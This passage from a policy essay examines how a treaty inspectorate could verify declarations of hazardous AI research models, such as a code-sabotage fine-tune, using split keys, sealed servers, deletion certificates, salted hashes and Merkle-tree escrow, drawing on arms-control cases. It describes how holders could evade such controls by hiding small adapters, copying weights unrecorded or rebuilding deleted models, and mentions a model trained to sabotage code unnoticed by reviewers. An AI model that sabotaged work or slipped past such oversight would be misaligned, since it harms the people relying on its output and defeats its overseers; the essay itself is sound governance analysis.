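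The laboratory and the inspectorate should therefore each hold a share of the key. If the key is 1011, the server picks a random share, 0110, and adds it to the key without carrying to get the other share, 1101. Adding the two shares the same way recovers the key. Either share alone reveals nothing about the key, because every possible key is still equally likely. The server combines the shares in its own memory for each session and then clears them. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes how, in confidential-computing mode, Nvidia's chips use signed commands to overwrite freed memory with zeros.

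With this arrangement, losing one share would end the research. A two-out-of-three scheme would let it continue. Suppose the key is 7. The server draws the line y = 7 + 3x, with a random slope of 3, and gives three parties its heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two points fix the line and therefore the key (2 × 10 − 13 = 7), while one point is compatible with any key. A rival state could hold the third share without being able to block the research alone. But two parties, rather than one, would then have to destroy their shares to make the key unrecoverable.

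The server also has to prevent the decrypted weights from leaving. Scher and Thiergart think keeping weights inside a closely monitored data centre is promising. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes tapping every wire that carries information in or out and hashing everything that passes. In MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, the operator similarly commits to its records, and inspectors later examine a random sample in a disconnected facility. Someone could still walk out with a disk, so a talk published by FAR.AI, *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, adds tamper-evident cameras and access controls that outsiders can check.

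For a small experiment, inspectors could limit the amount of data that leaves. The 385 programs in Laboratory A's study would take up about 1.5 megabytes, while its adapter is more than 250 times larger. A limit would not stop an artifact as small as the 38-kilobyte adapter that Turner and Soligo trained, which could easily be hidden among the results.

Transfers need signatures from both sides. When Laboratory A sends University B the adapter, it encrypts the file for the university's sealed server, and both sign a record of the hash, the date and the two machines. The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It requires something similar for chips sent abroad: the sender and receiver must agree on routing, custody and receipt with the agency. Unlike a chip, a model also stays with the sender, so each transfer adds a holder to the list.

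At the retention date, the inspectorate destroys its own share of the key. If decryption requires both shares, every encrypted copy becomes unreadable, including forgotten backups. The inspectors don't have to know whether Laboratory A destroyed its share too, but they do have to know that nobody copied theirs, and other states would have to trust them about that.

All these measures depend on what happened before they began:

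| Arrangement | What it assumes about the time before |
|---|---|
| Encryption from creation | Nobody had already trained the same model on another machine |
| Split keys | No single party ever had the whole key |
| Use only inside logged hardware | No readable copy left before the monitoring started |
| Signed transfers | The first list of holders was complete |
| Destruction of the keys | Nobody had saved the decrypted weights or a second copy of the key |

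Laboratory A could have trained an identical specimen on another server the day before, and no custody record would show it. The problem is worse for models that already exist when an agreement begins, because their makers may have copied them freely for years. Inspectors could encrypt those models and record every later transfer, but for the earlier period they would have to rely on old logs, backups and interviews.

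### When does an artifact count as deleted?

If Laboratory A can't produce the specimen during an inspection, it could claim to have already deleted it. Under MIRI's draft treaty, such a claim wouldn't be enough for chips, which count as working until the agency certifies their destruction. The text from If Anyone Builds It also bars states from destroying chips without the agency's oversight. The agency approves the method and records the result in a destruction certificate. Nobody may salvage or resell parts without permission.

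The draft doesn't apply this rule to models, but a declaration scheme could. An artifact would count as held until the inspectorate had certified the destruction of its declared copies or their key. Inspectors would hash the file and finish any tests before deletion, so a laboratory couldn't delete awkward evidence. As an equivalent of the ban on salvage, the certificate should cover both the adapter and the merged copy, because anyone with the merged copy can subtract the public base model to recover the adapter's correction, apart from rounding errors. The short-lived checkpoints exempted earlier would have to stay exempt, because inspectors couldn't watch thousands of routine deletions.

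A destruction certificate for a model would still be weaker evidence than one for a chip. It should therefore state which disks and key shares the inspectors saw destroyed, and when, without claiming that the model no longer exists. The inspectorate should keep the hash on its register so that it can recognise any copy that turns up later as a breach.

### Rebuilding what was deleted

Deleting the specimen does little to limit Laboratory A if the base model, dataset and training settings survive. The laboratory could rebuild the specimen in less than half an hour, using the same records that let inspectors repeat the training. With the same chips and software, the new file would have the same hash. The training run is too small to need a report under MIRI's draft, so the laboratory could do this without telling anyone.

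Deleting the dataset would help a little, but the laboratory could generate the conversations again from the saved prompts and random seeds. If it deleted those too, its researchers would still remember what they had asked for. They could write new prompts and use them to train the public base model, which nobody can delete. The resulting model would sabotage code about as well and have a different hash.

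Deletion is more useful when a model is hard to rebuild. Laboratory A's eight-chip server would take about five months to retrain the distilled 7-billion-weight model considered earlier. A model trained by reinforcement learning on live web pages might be impossible to reproduce exactly. Inspectors should supervise the deletion of such models most closely. Deleting a fine-tune that is easy to redo mainly leaves fewer files for a thief to steal.

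### Keep it or destroy it early?

Researchers have good reasons to keep a hazardous model after their study ends. Another team may suspect that reviewers missed the sabotage only because of a quirk in that model, and may need the same model to find out. Inspectors may also need it later. If a whistleblower claims in 2028 that the model could also break into networks, inspectors can test the claim only if they can still obtain the model, and by then they may have better tests.

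However, each extra year gives thieves another chance to steal the model and the holder more time to find a new use for it. If each site had a hypothetical 2% chance of losing its copy to a thief in any year, two sites would have about a 4% chance of at least one theft in one year and 18% in five. US rules already set deadlines for diagnostic laboratories to destroy or transfer certain dangerous pathogens they identify, so there is a precedent for limiting how long holders can keep dangerous material.

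Destroying the specimen early seems better. The laboratory could destroy every working copy when the experiment ends and keep only the dataset and training records, encrypted under a split key. Anyone with a good reason to re-examine the model could ask for both shares of the key, rebuild the model on a sealed server and check the hash. The dataset is also hazardous, so it would need its own retention date.

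The case for keeping the weights is much stronger if a model is too expensive to rebuild or can't be reproduced exactly, but these models are also likely to be among the most dangerous to lose. One encrypted copy should be enough, kept for perhaps two years after the study, with an extension only for a named replication or an open investigation. If nobody obtains an extension, the inspectorate destroys its share of the key on the agreed date.

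## How were false declarations found out under earlier arms-control treaties?

States have given international inspectors false or incomplete lists of plutonium, nerve gas, missiles and germs. Physical traces, conflicting records, defectors and access to new sites eventually exposed these lists, sometimes more than ten years later. A research model could leave some of the same kinds of evidence, but usually less, because deleting a file leaves no waste tank or bomb casing behind.

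### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea sent the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) its first list of nuclear material on 4 May 1992. It claimed to have extracted plutonium from reactor fuel only once, in 1990. According to Fischer's *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (1997), North Korea showed inspectors less than 100 grams.

Inspectors took samples of the plutonium North Korea had declared and of the waste that supposedly came from the same operation. Plutonium comes in several forms, called isotopes, and their proportions depend on how long the fuel spent in the reactor, so plutonium and waste from one batch of fuel should match. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) says that inconsistencies began to emerge in July 1992, two months after the declaration. The plutonium didn't match the waste,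 and neither fitted the declared history of the fuel. The IAEA concluded that North Korea had extracted plutonium several times, but it couldn't tell whether the undeclared amount was grams or kilograms.

More waste samples might have settled the question. American satellite images showed two undeclared buildings of the kind that usually store nuclear waste. North Korea had tried to disguise them by planting trees. It let IAEA officials see the visible storey of one building but not the level below ground. In February 1993 the IAEA formally requested access to both sites. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military and that the IAEA had used information from a third party. The IAEA replied that its own samples had already cast doubt on the declaration, and its board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April.

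In May 1994 North Korea unloaded the fuel from its reactor so hastily that inspectors could no longer reconstruct the fuel's history. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) says the agency never managed to verify North Korea's 1992 declaration.

North Korea was caught because some of the plutonium it declared came from undeclared work. A laboratory could be caught in a similar way, since repeating a declared model's training can reveal that it came from an undeclared hacking model. But if the hacking model had no declared descendants, nothing on the list would look wrong. A laboratory could also destroy the evidence, as North Korea did, by deleting its checkpoints and training logs.

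### Iraq's "full, final and complete" disclosures

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to disclose and give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. A UN commission called UNSCOM checked the disclosures. In May 1992 and again in March 1995, Iraq declared that its biological programme had been a small defensive research project with ten staff.

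UNSCOM already had good evidence that this was false. In autumn 1994 it had tried to account for all the equipment and growth medium (nutrients for growing bacteria) that Iraq had acquired. According to a UN account on the Federation of American Scientists website, this review and interviews with more than 50 Iraqis convinced UNSCOM that Iraq was hiding a full-scale weapons programme.

The UN's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) describes how Iraq's account then changed. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted making biological agents for an offensive programme but denied putting any into weapons. It repeated the denial in a written disclosure on 4 August. Three days later Hussein Kamel, a general who had run the weapons programmes, left for Jordan. On 17 August Iraq withdrew the disclosure and admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. On 20 August an Iraqi minister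 directed inspectors to a farm, where they found more than half a million pages of documents in a locked chicken house. Iraq had claimed that it destroyed all such records in 1991.

Before Kamel defected, UNSCOM had worked out from the growth medium and the interviews that the biological programme existed. His defection prompted Iraq to admit to the weapons and hand over the documents, which also exposed lies about chemical weapons. Iraq had described its work on the nerve agent VX as laboratory-scale production that lasted 17 months, but UNSCOM now concluded that it had lasted more than five years and reached an industrial scale.

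Iraq also lied about how many missiles it had secretly destroyed in 1991, declaring 89 when the real number was 83. The inflated figure helped hide test flights and Iraq's production of its own engines. A laboratory could similarly report deleting a copy that it had sent elsewhere.

Laboratory tests and a document also contradicted Iraq's declarations about its chemical weapons. The UN's *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives* (1999) reports that laboratories found breakdown products of nerve agents, particularly VX, on pieces of warheads that Iraq said had never held chemical agents. In July 1998, inspectors had also found a document showing that Iraq used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared, so thousands more might have been left in 1991. Iraq took the document back from the chief inspector.

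The closest equivalent to a chemical residue for a model is a fragment of weights on a badly wiped disk. Inspectors might be able to compare it with known models, but a shredded or properly encrypted disk would give them nothing to compare. Records are more promising evidence. Laboratory A's staff would probably leave messages, code changes, backups and job logs, some of which may be on other companies' computers. If the laboratory had paid another company to have its model write the 20,000 conversations, the seller should have a bill. Iraq's purchases of growth medium were more revealing because it had few innocent uses for so much of it, whereas chips and ordinary text have many.

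### Syria's chemical weapons

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta led to threats of air strikes. It declared 41 facilities at 23 sites, according to Al-Bab (2025), a website on the Arab world. All the banned chemicals it declared were shipped out of the country in 2014 to be destroyed. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance with the convention, certified only the removal of the declared chemicals, but some people on social media took this as proof that Syria had no chemical weapons left.

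The OPCW could not confirm that Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons was accurate or complete. Bashar al-Assad's government amended it 20 times, but 19 of the OPCW's 26 original questions were still open in June 2025, according to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria's chemical weapons stockpile* (2025). By then, rebels had overthrown Assad and the new government had promised to cooperate. In May 2026, inspectors visited undeclared sites and found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets. AP (2026) reported that the OPCW had reason to suspect roughly 100 sites beyond those Syria had declared.

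Syria's new mission to the OPCW counted 54 bombs like those used in a 2017 attack and 25 surface-to-surface munitions like those used in Ghouta, according to the news site Arab 48. UN News' *Syria* reports that the government also handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents and helped with 32 inspection visits. France warned that the finds were only beginning to reveal the hidden programme, while Russia questioned how quickly the OPCW was assigning blame. In September 2026 Syria was still working with inspectors to destroy the weapons, according to the state news agency (Hammoud, 2026, *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability*).

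Amending a declaration 20 times doesn't in itself prove bad faith. The head of the IAEA said of North Korea's first report that such inconsistencies were "by no means unique", since states often make mistakes. The timing of a correction is more revealing. UNSCOM noted that Iraq mostly provided new information only when the commission clearly had it from another source. An honest laboratory would correct some of its errors before anyone asked about them, and dated commitments in a register of models would make it easy to see if a laboratory never did.

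The breakthrough in Syria came from a change of government rather than a new inspection method. In Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*, an analyst said the new leaders were cooperating in return for sanctions relief, not because outside enforcement had finally worked. A new government or owner could likewise open an AI laboratory's records, but the models might be gone by then. A departing manager could wipe a disk overnight, whereas chemical weapons are hard to destroy secretly and can last for years. Mustard agent in shells recovered in Iraq after seven years was still 94–97% pure.

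### Biodefence reports without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has something close to a declaration of hazardous research. Since 1987 its parties have agreed to exchange reports by 15 April each year on their laboratories, biodefence programmes, disease outbreaks, relevant publications and vaccine factories. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, note that the convention has no formal way to verify compliance. Its support unit has three full-time staff, who help states with the reports but don't inspect anything. There are no routine visits that might reveal a laboratory missing from a state's report.

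The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, from 1973 to 1991, a period that included the first years of these reports. It employed more than 50,000 people and produced large quantities of anthrax and smallpox. Wasil and colleagues write that the programme became known only when Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989 and Ken Alibek to the United States in 1992.

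Evidence from defectors carries over most directly to AI, because people can describe a model even after someone has deleted it. But Biopreparat shows that the earlier calculations about whistleblowers may be too optimistic. If each employee had independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing the programme in a given year, the chance of exposure that year would have been over 99% at the programme's full size. Yet it had run for 16 years when Pasechnik defected. Many employees probably didn't know the programme's purpose, and those who did had strong reasons to keep quiet. The specimen's six users might not talk either, especially if they worked for a state.

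Efforts to add verification to the convention failed in 2001, when the United States rejected the proposed measures, partly out of concern for companies' secrets. Its ambassador said they would "still permit a potential proliferator to conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". The MIRI draft treaty's chip register has the same gap, since it leaves out Laboratory A's server.

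### Are these cases typical?

In the three cases with inspectors, serious doubts arose much sooner than proof:

| Case | False declaration | Serious doubts | Proof or admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, plutonium | May 1992 | July 1992 | Inspectors never established the amount |
| Iraq, biological weapons | May 1992 | Autumn 1994 | July and August 1995 |
| Syria, chemical weapons | 2013 | 2014 | May 2026 |

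Inspectors who doubted a declaration needed the government's cooperation to prove it false. Even a delay of three years, as in Iraq, would be a long time in AI, where a hazardous model could be out of date before anyone confirmed that it existed.

Wasil and colleagues looked at one case of actual or suspected non-compliance for each of five agreements. Besides the Soviet and Syrian cases, they describe Iran's secret nuclear work, which an opposition group exposed in 2002, supporting the idea that outsiders often provide the first evidence. In the other two cases, however, Russia openly stopped inspections under New START, a nuclear arms treaty with the United States, and critics accused it of obstructing an export-control arrangement that has no inspectors. Five well-known cases can't show how often declarations are false, and nobody can count the undiscovered ones.

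Inspectors can sometimes get much closer to establishing that a declaration is complete, as they did in South Africa. After it gave up its nuclear weapons, South Africa let the IAEA go anywhere at any time to reconstruct the programme, according to Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*. They also explain that the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991 revealed a weakness in the IAEA's system, which had concentrated on declared material in declared facilities. An AI inspectorate that only matched files to declared hashes would have the same weakness.

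Uppsala University has a larger dataset, which covers 99 verified compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. It records how treaties arranged verification, but not how many false declarations inspectors caught. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, found that the parties inspected each other in 95% of the bilateral cases, and that inspectors came from an international body in 47% of the multilateral cases. Inspectors under a treaty between only the United States and China would therefore probably come from the rival state, which makes the cases in the table an uncertain guide to such a treaty.

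Andersson Sundén and colleagues also found that states tend not to request challenge inspections when the suspected violator has a powerful ally. They suggest that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state has to make an accusation. This makes sense for large training runs, but the specimen's 22 minutes of training wouldn't trigger an inspection. For small models, the trigger could be an undeclared file found outside the laboratory or a staff report that inspectors can confirm.

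### How much doubt is acceptable?

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed visits to suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three visits a year, and the United States wanted seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, rather than scientific findings. The talks on a full ban failed, and the treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

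Suppose there are 100 suspicious tremors a year, ten of them secret nuclear tests, and inspectors choose which to visit at random. Three visits would have a 27% chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 53% chance. Seismologists can improve these estimates, but their science can't determine whether a 53% chance is enough. The limit of 20 challenge inspections a year in the MIRI draft treaty is also a choice about what chance of detection is enough.

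Opponents of an agreement can also exploit any doubt that verification leaves. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, notes that critics of a test ban pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but supporters replied that it would be difficult and risky. Critics of a model register could always point to the possibility of a hidden copy on a memory stick, and if they insisted on certainty, no agreement on hazardous models could satisfy them.

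Daley recommends that states jointly test verification methods against agreed threats, and publish the error ranges, before their negotiating positions become fixed. States would still have to decide how much risk to accept, but it would be harder for them to present a political objection as a technical one.

Governments have accepted large gaps in what they knew when they had something more urgent to prevent. Fischer writes that in 1994 the United States decided it could accept not knowing how much plutonium North Korea had already extracted, but could not accept further extraction. A treaty on AI models could similarly accept that nobody will ever fully account for models made before it began, and apply its strictest rules to new ones.

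The parties would also have to decide who bears the burden of proof. In August 1998 Iraq argued that UNSCOM should either show that the country still had banned weapons or declare that it had complied. UNSCOM refused because Iraq controlled the most important information. That was reasonable, but missing records don't prove that weapons exist. After the 2003 invasion, search teams found old chemical shells but no stockpiles. An inspectorate that can't account for a model should report that it can't, without claiming that the laboratory still has the model.

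### Can a false declaration still be useful?

North Korea's declaration was false, but it helped inspectors discover this. Fischer notes that it listed a reprocessing plant and three reactors that the IAEA had not officially known about, and the samples that showed it was false came from material North Korea had declared. Syria's declaration was incomplete, but it led to the destruction of every banned chemical it listed.

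Iraq's March 1995 declaration was so far from the evidence that UNSCOM saw no point in starting to verify it. The August 1995 version was also false, and UNSCOM had advised Iraq not to submit it because of its obvious gaps. UNSCOM still treated it as a breakthrough because Iraq had finally admitted to an offensive programme, and inspectors began checking the details and asking other countries about Iraq's suppliers. Years later UNMOVIC, which replaced UNSCOM, was still using Iraq's old declarations to compile its list of unresolved questions.

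False declarations can also mislead inspectors for years. The UN admitted in its 1999 letter that Iraq had "very substantially misled" UNSCOM during the commission's first four years. UNSCOM had to revise favourable conclusions that it had reached mainly by taking Iraq's declarations at face value. Even in 1999, many of its calculations of what was missing started from totals that Iraq had declared but nobody had fully verified.

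An incomplete declaration seems better than none, as long as inspectors test its claims and it is detailed enough for one part to contradict another. A list of hashes alone gives inspectors very little to test. If a laboratory also declares its training runs, data suppliers, staff and planned experiments, inspectors can compare these entries with each other and with outside records, but a rival would learn much more from them than from the hashes.

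## What would declarations reveal to rivals, and how much can be hidden?

A full record of the model would reveal to a rival what Laboratory A has made, what it is worried about and where it keeps the files. Cryptography can hide most of this for a time while still binding the laboratory to what it wrote. But someone eventually has to open and read the entries to check them against the real models.

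### What each field gives away

The hash of secret weights reveals almost nothing, because nobody can work back from it to the file. But a rival can hash every model on the public download sites and compare the results with the declaration, so it would recognise the specimen's public base model at once. Matching hashes also link records, so if Laboratory A and University B both list the adapter's hash, anyone who sees both lists learns that they are working together.

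A declared file size gives rivals a good estimate of the number of weights. It tells them nothing new about the specimen, because its base model is public, but a 3-terabyte file would suggest that an unreleased model had about 1.5 trillion weights, at two bytes per weight. Laboratories could instead declare a range, such as 100 to 200 GB, which would be nearly as useful to inspectors searching a disk.

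An honest lineage entry can disclose a model that the laboratory hasn't announced. If a laboratory's latest public model is version 5 and it declares a sabotage model built on version 7, its competitors learn that version 7 exists and is finished enough to fine-tune. The training data entry can also help others build a sabotage model, since they learn from it that 20,000 conversations were enough.

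The declared purpose shows what the laboratory is studying and where it thinks it may be weak. The specimen's entry suggests that Laboratory A doesn't know whether its reviewers would catch sabotaged code. An attacker would want to know that, and would want the results even more.

The entries for holders and sites are the most useful to a thief. A thief needs only University B's adapter, and a university may well be easier to break into than a large company. A thief could also bribe or threaten any of the six named users. Rivals have shared locations before. Scher and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their strategic arms under START I, in a classified agreement, though a missile is much harder to steal than a copy of a file.

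Rivals can learn from the number and timing of entries, even without reading any of the fields. If a laboratory declares about four artifacts a month for a year and then 40 in one month, its rivals will guess that it has a new base model or research programme. The laboratory could hide its pace by sending exactly 15 entries every Friday and leaving most of them blank.

### Why short entries need a salt

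Laboratories could publish hashes of the sensitive fields instead of the fields themselves. Hashing alone wouldn't hide them, because the entries are short and predictable. Suppose a rival knows that there are 200 possible holders, 50 likely purposes and 3,650 possible retention dates. The number of combinations is

200 × 50 × 3,650 = 36.5 million

The rival can hash each combination and check whether it matches the published value. A graphics card that tries ten billion combinations a second would finish in about four milliseconds.

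The laboratory can prevent this by hashing the entry together with a salt, a secret random number that it reveals only when it opens the entry. With a 128-bit salt, the rival would have to try all 36.5 million combinations with each of 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible salts. Even at 10²¹ attempts a second, this would take about 4 × 10¹⁷ years.

The salt has to be long. Patton and Podvig's *Verification Without a Treaty* (2025), a report from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, adds a ten-digit random number to each entry in an example list of missile silos. With 300 possible silos, there are 3 × 10¹² combinations to try. If the state published full-length hashes, the same graphics card could try them all in five minutes. The list is only an illustration, and a real one would need much longer random numbers.

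Each field also needs its own salt. If every field in the specimen's record shared one, opening the retention date would reveal the salt, and a rival could then guess the holder and purpose as easily as before.

### A sealed list that opens in stages

Philippe and colleagues designed their cryptographic escrow for a state that fears handing over a list of targets. The United States had asked North Korea for the locations of its nuclear weapons and facilities, and if the talks had collapsed, such a list could have guided an attack. Under the scheme, North Korea would commit to a complete declaration by publishing a single hash, then reveal the entries as the talks progressed.

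Each entry has layers. For a storage site, the outer message contains a random number from North Korea, another from an outside party, and the facility's type, coordinates and status. The outer message also contains the hash of an inner message, which gives the number of warheads and missiles and the amounts of uranium and plutonium. North Korea could reveal the outer message when the two sides planned an inspection, and the inner one shortly before the inspectors arrived.

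The entries go into a Merkle tree arranged like a map. Philippe and colleagues lay a grid over the country, from 37.5 to 43.5 degrees north and from 124 to 131 degrees east. With a point at every minute of latitude and longitude, which is roughly every mile, the grid has

7 × 6 × 60² = 151,200 points

They write each of a point's two grid numbers as nine binary digits and join them. The 18 digits give a path through the tree, say left for 0 and right for 1, so every point has its own leaf. Each leaf holds a commitment either to a site's entry or to the statement that nothing is there. Only 100 to 200 leaves would describe real sites.

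This arrangement lets North Korea answer a question about one place without revealing anything about the others. If American analysts suspect an undeclared site, they name its coordinates. North Korea opens that leaf and supplies the 18 neighbouring hashes that connect it to the published one. If the leaf describes a site, the two sides can wait for a planned inspection. If the leaf is empty, inspectors visit to check that nothing banned is there. North Korea can't adjust its answer, because it fixed every leaf at the start.

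For example, suppose a map has only four points, numbered 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the only site is at 10. To prove that it declared nothing at 01, the state opens leaf 01 and hands over the hash of leaf 00 and the combined hash of leaves 10 and 11. The other side can recompute the root but learns nothing about 10. The empty leaves need salts too, because otherwise they would all have the same hash and the other side could tell that 00 was also empty.

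The escrow proves early on that the list hasn't changed and shows whether it includes a particular place. Inspectors can't check whether the entries are true until they visit.

Committing early would also let a state open its old entries later to show a particular warhead's history, as Glaser and Philippe (2017) pointed out in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*. AI laboratories could start making such commitments now. If a treaty came into force in 2030, a laboratory could then open its records from 2027 and prove that it had not written them later to satisfy the treaty.

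### A model has no coordinates

Layered declarations would suit research models well. Laboratory A could put the type of hazard in the outer layer, the base model and purpose in a second layer, and the holders and sites in a third that it opens only for an inspection.

The map is harder to adapt. Nuclear sites don't move, and satellites can photograph them before they are declared, so analysts can ask about specific coordinates. An analyst who suspects that Laboratory A has an undeclared hacking model has no similar identifier to ask about. The tree could use a different key, but each obvious choice has a weakness.

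| Key to the tree | Question inspectors could ask | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the file | Did you declare this file? | Inspectors must already have the file, and changing one bit leads to a different leaf |
| Coordinates of the building | What did you declare at this address? | The laboratory can copy a model to another building in minutes |
| Type of hazard | Which hacking models did you declare? | The laboratory can list the model under another type |
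| Server and run number | What did run 4,117 on this server produce? | It covers only servers that inspectors have registered |

A tree with a leaf for every possible hash would have 2²⁵⁶ leaves, far too many to store. Philippe and colleagues mention other data structures that don't require the state to keep data for every empty leaf, so this problem is solvable. The larger problem is that inspectors who have only heard a rumour about a model don't know its hash.

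Declaring building coordinates works for North Korea partly because the plan has it agree not to move weapons between sites. Satellites could watch for those movements, but they can't detect someone moving a model file.

Run numbers seem the most promising. A sealed server could count its own training runs, so the laboratory couldn't skip a number. Every run would have a leaf, whether or not it produced anything hazardous. Inspectors could then pick a run at random and require the laboratory to show what it produced. This would expose some harmless research, and it would miss anything the laboratory trained on an unregistered machine.

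Under staged opening, an entry also has to open before the specimen it describes is deleted. A nuclear site will usually still exist when its entry opens years later, but Laboratory A must delete the specimen by 30 June 2027. If the entry stayed sealed until 2029, inspectors could read the description but no longer examine the file.

Sealed hashes wouldn't help anyone identify a stolen model, either. If the model appeared on a public website, the quickest way to recognise it would be to look up its hash. Laboratories should therefore give the inspectorate plain hashes from the beginning and give rivals only salted ones.

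### Passports with proofs

Perry and Zhukov's warhead passports, the chained records described earlier, use zero-knowledge proofs to show that an entry follows the rules without revealing its contents.

Each passport entry has eleven fields, including the time, location, status, operation and staff. The state salts and hashes every field separately, combines the results in a Merkle tree, and sends the other side the root. It also sends a proof that the entry follows from the previous one under the treaty's rules. Under those rules, for example, the time must move forward, a journey must take a reasonable number of hours, and dismantling must happen at a designated site.

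The other side can't tell which entries belong to the same warhead, or even how many warheads there are. It can learn more through challenges, in which it picks an entry and asks to see certain fields. In one of Perry and Zhukov's examples, Russia asks for the location and operation in an American entry and learns that the entry records maintenance at the Pantex plant in Texas. The reply also includes the link to the previous entry. Because the rules limit which events can follow each other, Russia can infer that the warhead was already in Texas and inactive as of the previous entry, even though nobody has opened that entry.

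Records of models would leak information in the same way. If the rules require a fine-tuned model to have as many weights as its base, disclosing the size of a model fine-tuned in a minor experiment would reveal the size of its secret base model.

The scheme also allows for accidents. In another example, Russia must complete a rail journey in 72 to 80 hours, but a blizzard delays the train by a day. Russia can't prove that it met the time limit, so it marks the entry as an exception and reveals the explanation. The United States can accept the explanation or refer it to a joint commission. A laboratory could use an exception to report an emergency copy it made when a server failed.

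In tests on a rented computer, each proof took about 37 minutes to prepare but less than 25 milliseconds to check. Laboratory A could train the specimen in less time than it would need to prove that the record followed the rules. The national hash functions account for much of the proving time. Poseidon is a hash function designed for such proofs. For one common step, Perry and Zhukov estimate that SHA-256 needs over 200 times as many constraints (the small equations that make up a proof) as Poseidon. Switching to Poseidon would save time, but both governments would have to trust it.

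These proofs cover short records, not models. Baker and colleagues note that, as of early 2025, zero-knowledge proofs of AI computations required a lot of computation and did not keep the model's architecture secret.

A valid proof shows that the records follow the rules, but the records could still be false. Perry and Zhukov expect the American and Russian databases to be accurate because a state that loses track of a warhead risks its theft, and foreign intelligence might notice a fake second database. A laboratory has less to fear from losing count of the copies of a model, and satellites can't count them.

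Laboratory A would still have the adapter after sending it to University B, so the model's passport would have to split, with a separate history for each copy. A proof could then show that every recorded copy had a holder and a retention date no later than the original's. All the proofs would still be valid if someone made a copy without recording it.

### Demonstrations without a treaty

Patton and Podvig's report is about demonstrative verification, in which a state proves that it is keeping a promise without waiting for a treaty or a partner. Their main example is a state that promises to keep at least 200 of its 300 missile silos empty. It would work like this:

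1. The state publishes the locations of all 300 silos and a salted hash for each of the 200 empty ones.
2. Every six months, a public random number selects two hashes. The University of Chile runs one suitable source, which uses earthquake signals and data from Santiago's public transport.
3. The state opens both entries, and anyone can check them against the hashes. The random number also decides which of the two silos the state will show.
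4. The next day, the state opens that silo for commercial satellites to photograph, or broadcasts the opening live.

Satellites may not be able to see to the bottom of a silo. Patton and Podvig argue that an open cover could be enough to show that the silo is empty, because a state is very unlikely to leave a missile exposed to the weather.

Suppose the state secretly keeps 150 missiles instead of 100. Only 150 silos are then empty, so 50 of the 200 entries must be false. If these entries name loaded silos, each demonstration has a 25% chance of selecting one, and four demonstrations have a 68% chance of selecting at least one.

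The state could cheat more safely by listing 50 of the empty silos twice. The procedure opens two entries in each demonstration to catch such duplicates, but Patton and Podvig admit that the chance of catching one is small. Only 50 of the 19,900 possible pairs of entries would match, so the chance is about 0.25% per demonstration. The state can also issue a new list whenever it wants, which stops observers from collecting opened entries until two match. A better procedure would require a zero-knowledge proof that all 200 entries are different.

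The method reveals little about the other silos. Patton and Podvig calculate that observers would learn the locations of only 20 empty silos in ten years. Because each draw opens two entries, the total could reach 40, still a small part of the list.

A laboratory could adopt this method by itself. It would publish salted hashes of its records, use a public random number to choose one every six months, and show that record and the model to an outside auditor. This would prove that one entry was correct on one day, but give no evidence that the list was complete. Satellites can count all 300 silos on the silo list, but outsiders don't know how many hazardous models a laboratory has.

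The laboratory should also get much less notice. Patton and Podvig allow a day's notice because removing a missile takes many hours, but a laboratory could replace a file in minutes. The auditor should therefore seal the server before the draw.

The report also suggests that a state could place barriers or shipping containers in front of a warhead bunker, so that satellite radar would show whether anyone had moved them. Laboratory A could do something similar for an archived model by keeping it on an encrypted disk in a sealed cabinet, in view of a public camera. An intact seal would suggest that nobody had used that copy, though other copies might exist.

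### Waiting until the secrets expire

Podvig and Rodgers proposed deferred verification for nuclear disarmament in 2019. A state would declare all its fissile material at the start, including material inside warheads, which inspectors couldn't examine. Inspectors would check the declaration later, when the material left the weapons programme for disposal and no longer had any secret properties. Until then, the scheme would prove only that the state had committed itself to a total, not that the total was right.

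Checking deliveries against a declaration works for plutonium because plutonium can't be copied. If a state declares 1,000 kilograms and delivers 900, it must account for the other 100. But a laboratory could deliver every model on its list and still have copies of them all.

Deferring disclosure would still protect commercial secrets. If Laboratory A had built the specimen on its own unreleased model, it could commit to the base model's identity now and reveal it once the model was on sale. Competitors would then learn little that they couldn't find out elsewhere.

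Waiting until the end to inspect would be a bad way to control the hazard itself. Podvig and Rodgers want assurance that a state has no usable material left after it disarms, so a final check is enough for their purpose. A sabotage model could do its damage before that check. For as long as the laboratory has the model, inspectors should be able to check how it is secured, who holds it and how it behaves, even if the name of its base model stays sealed.

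### Can the inspectorate keep a secret?

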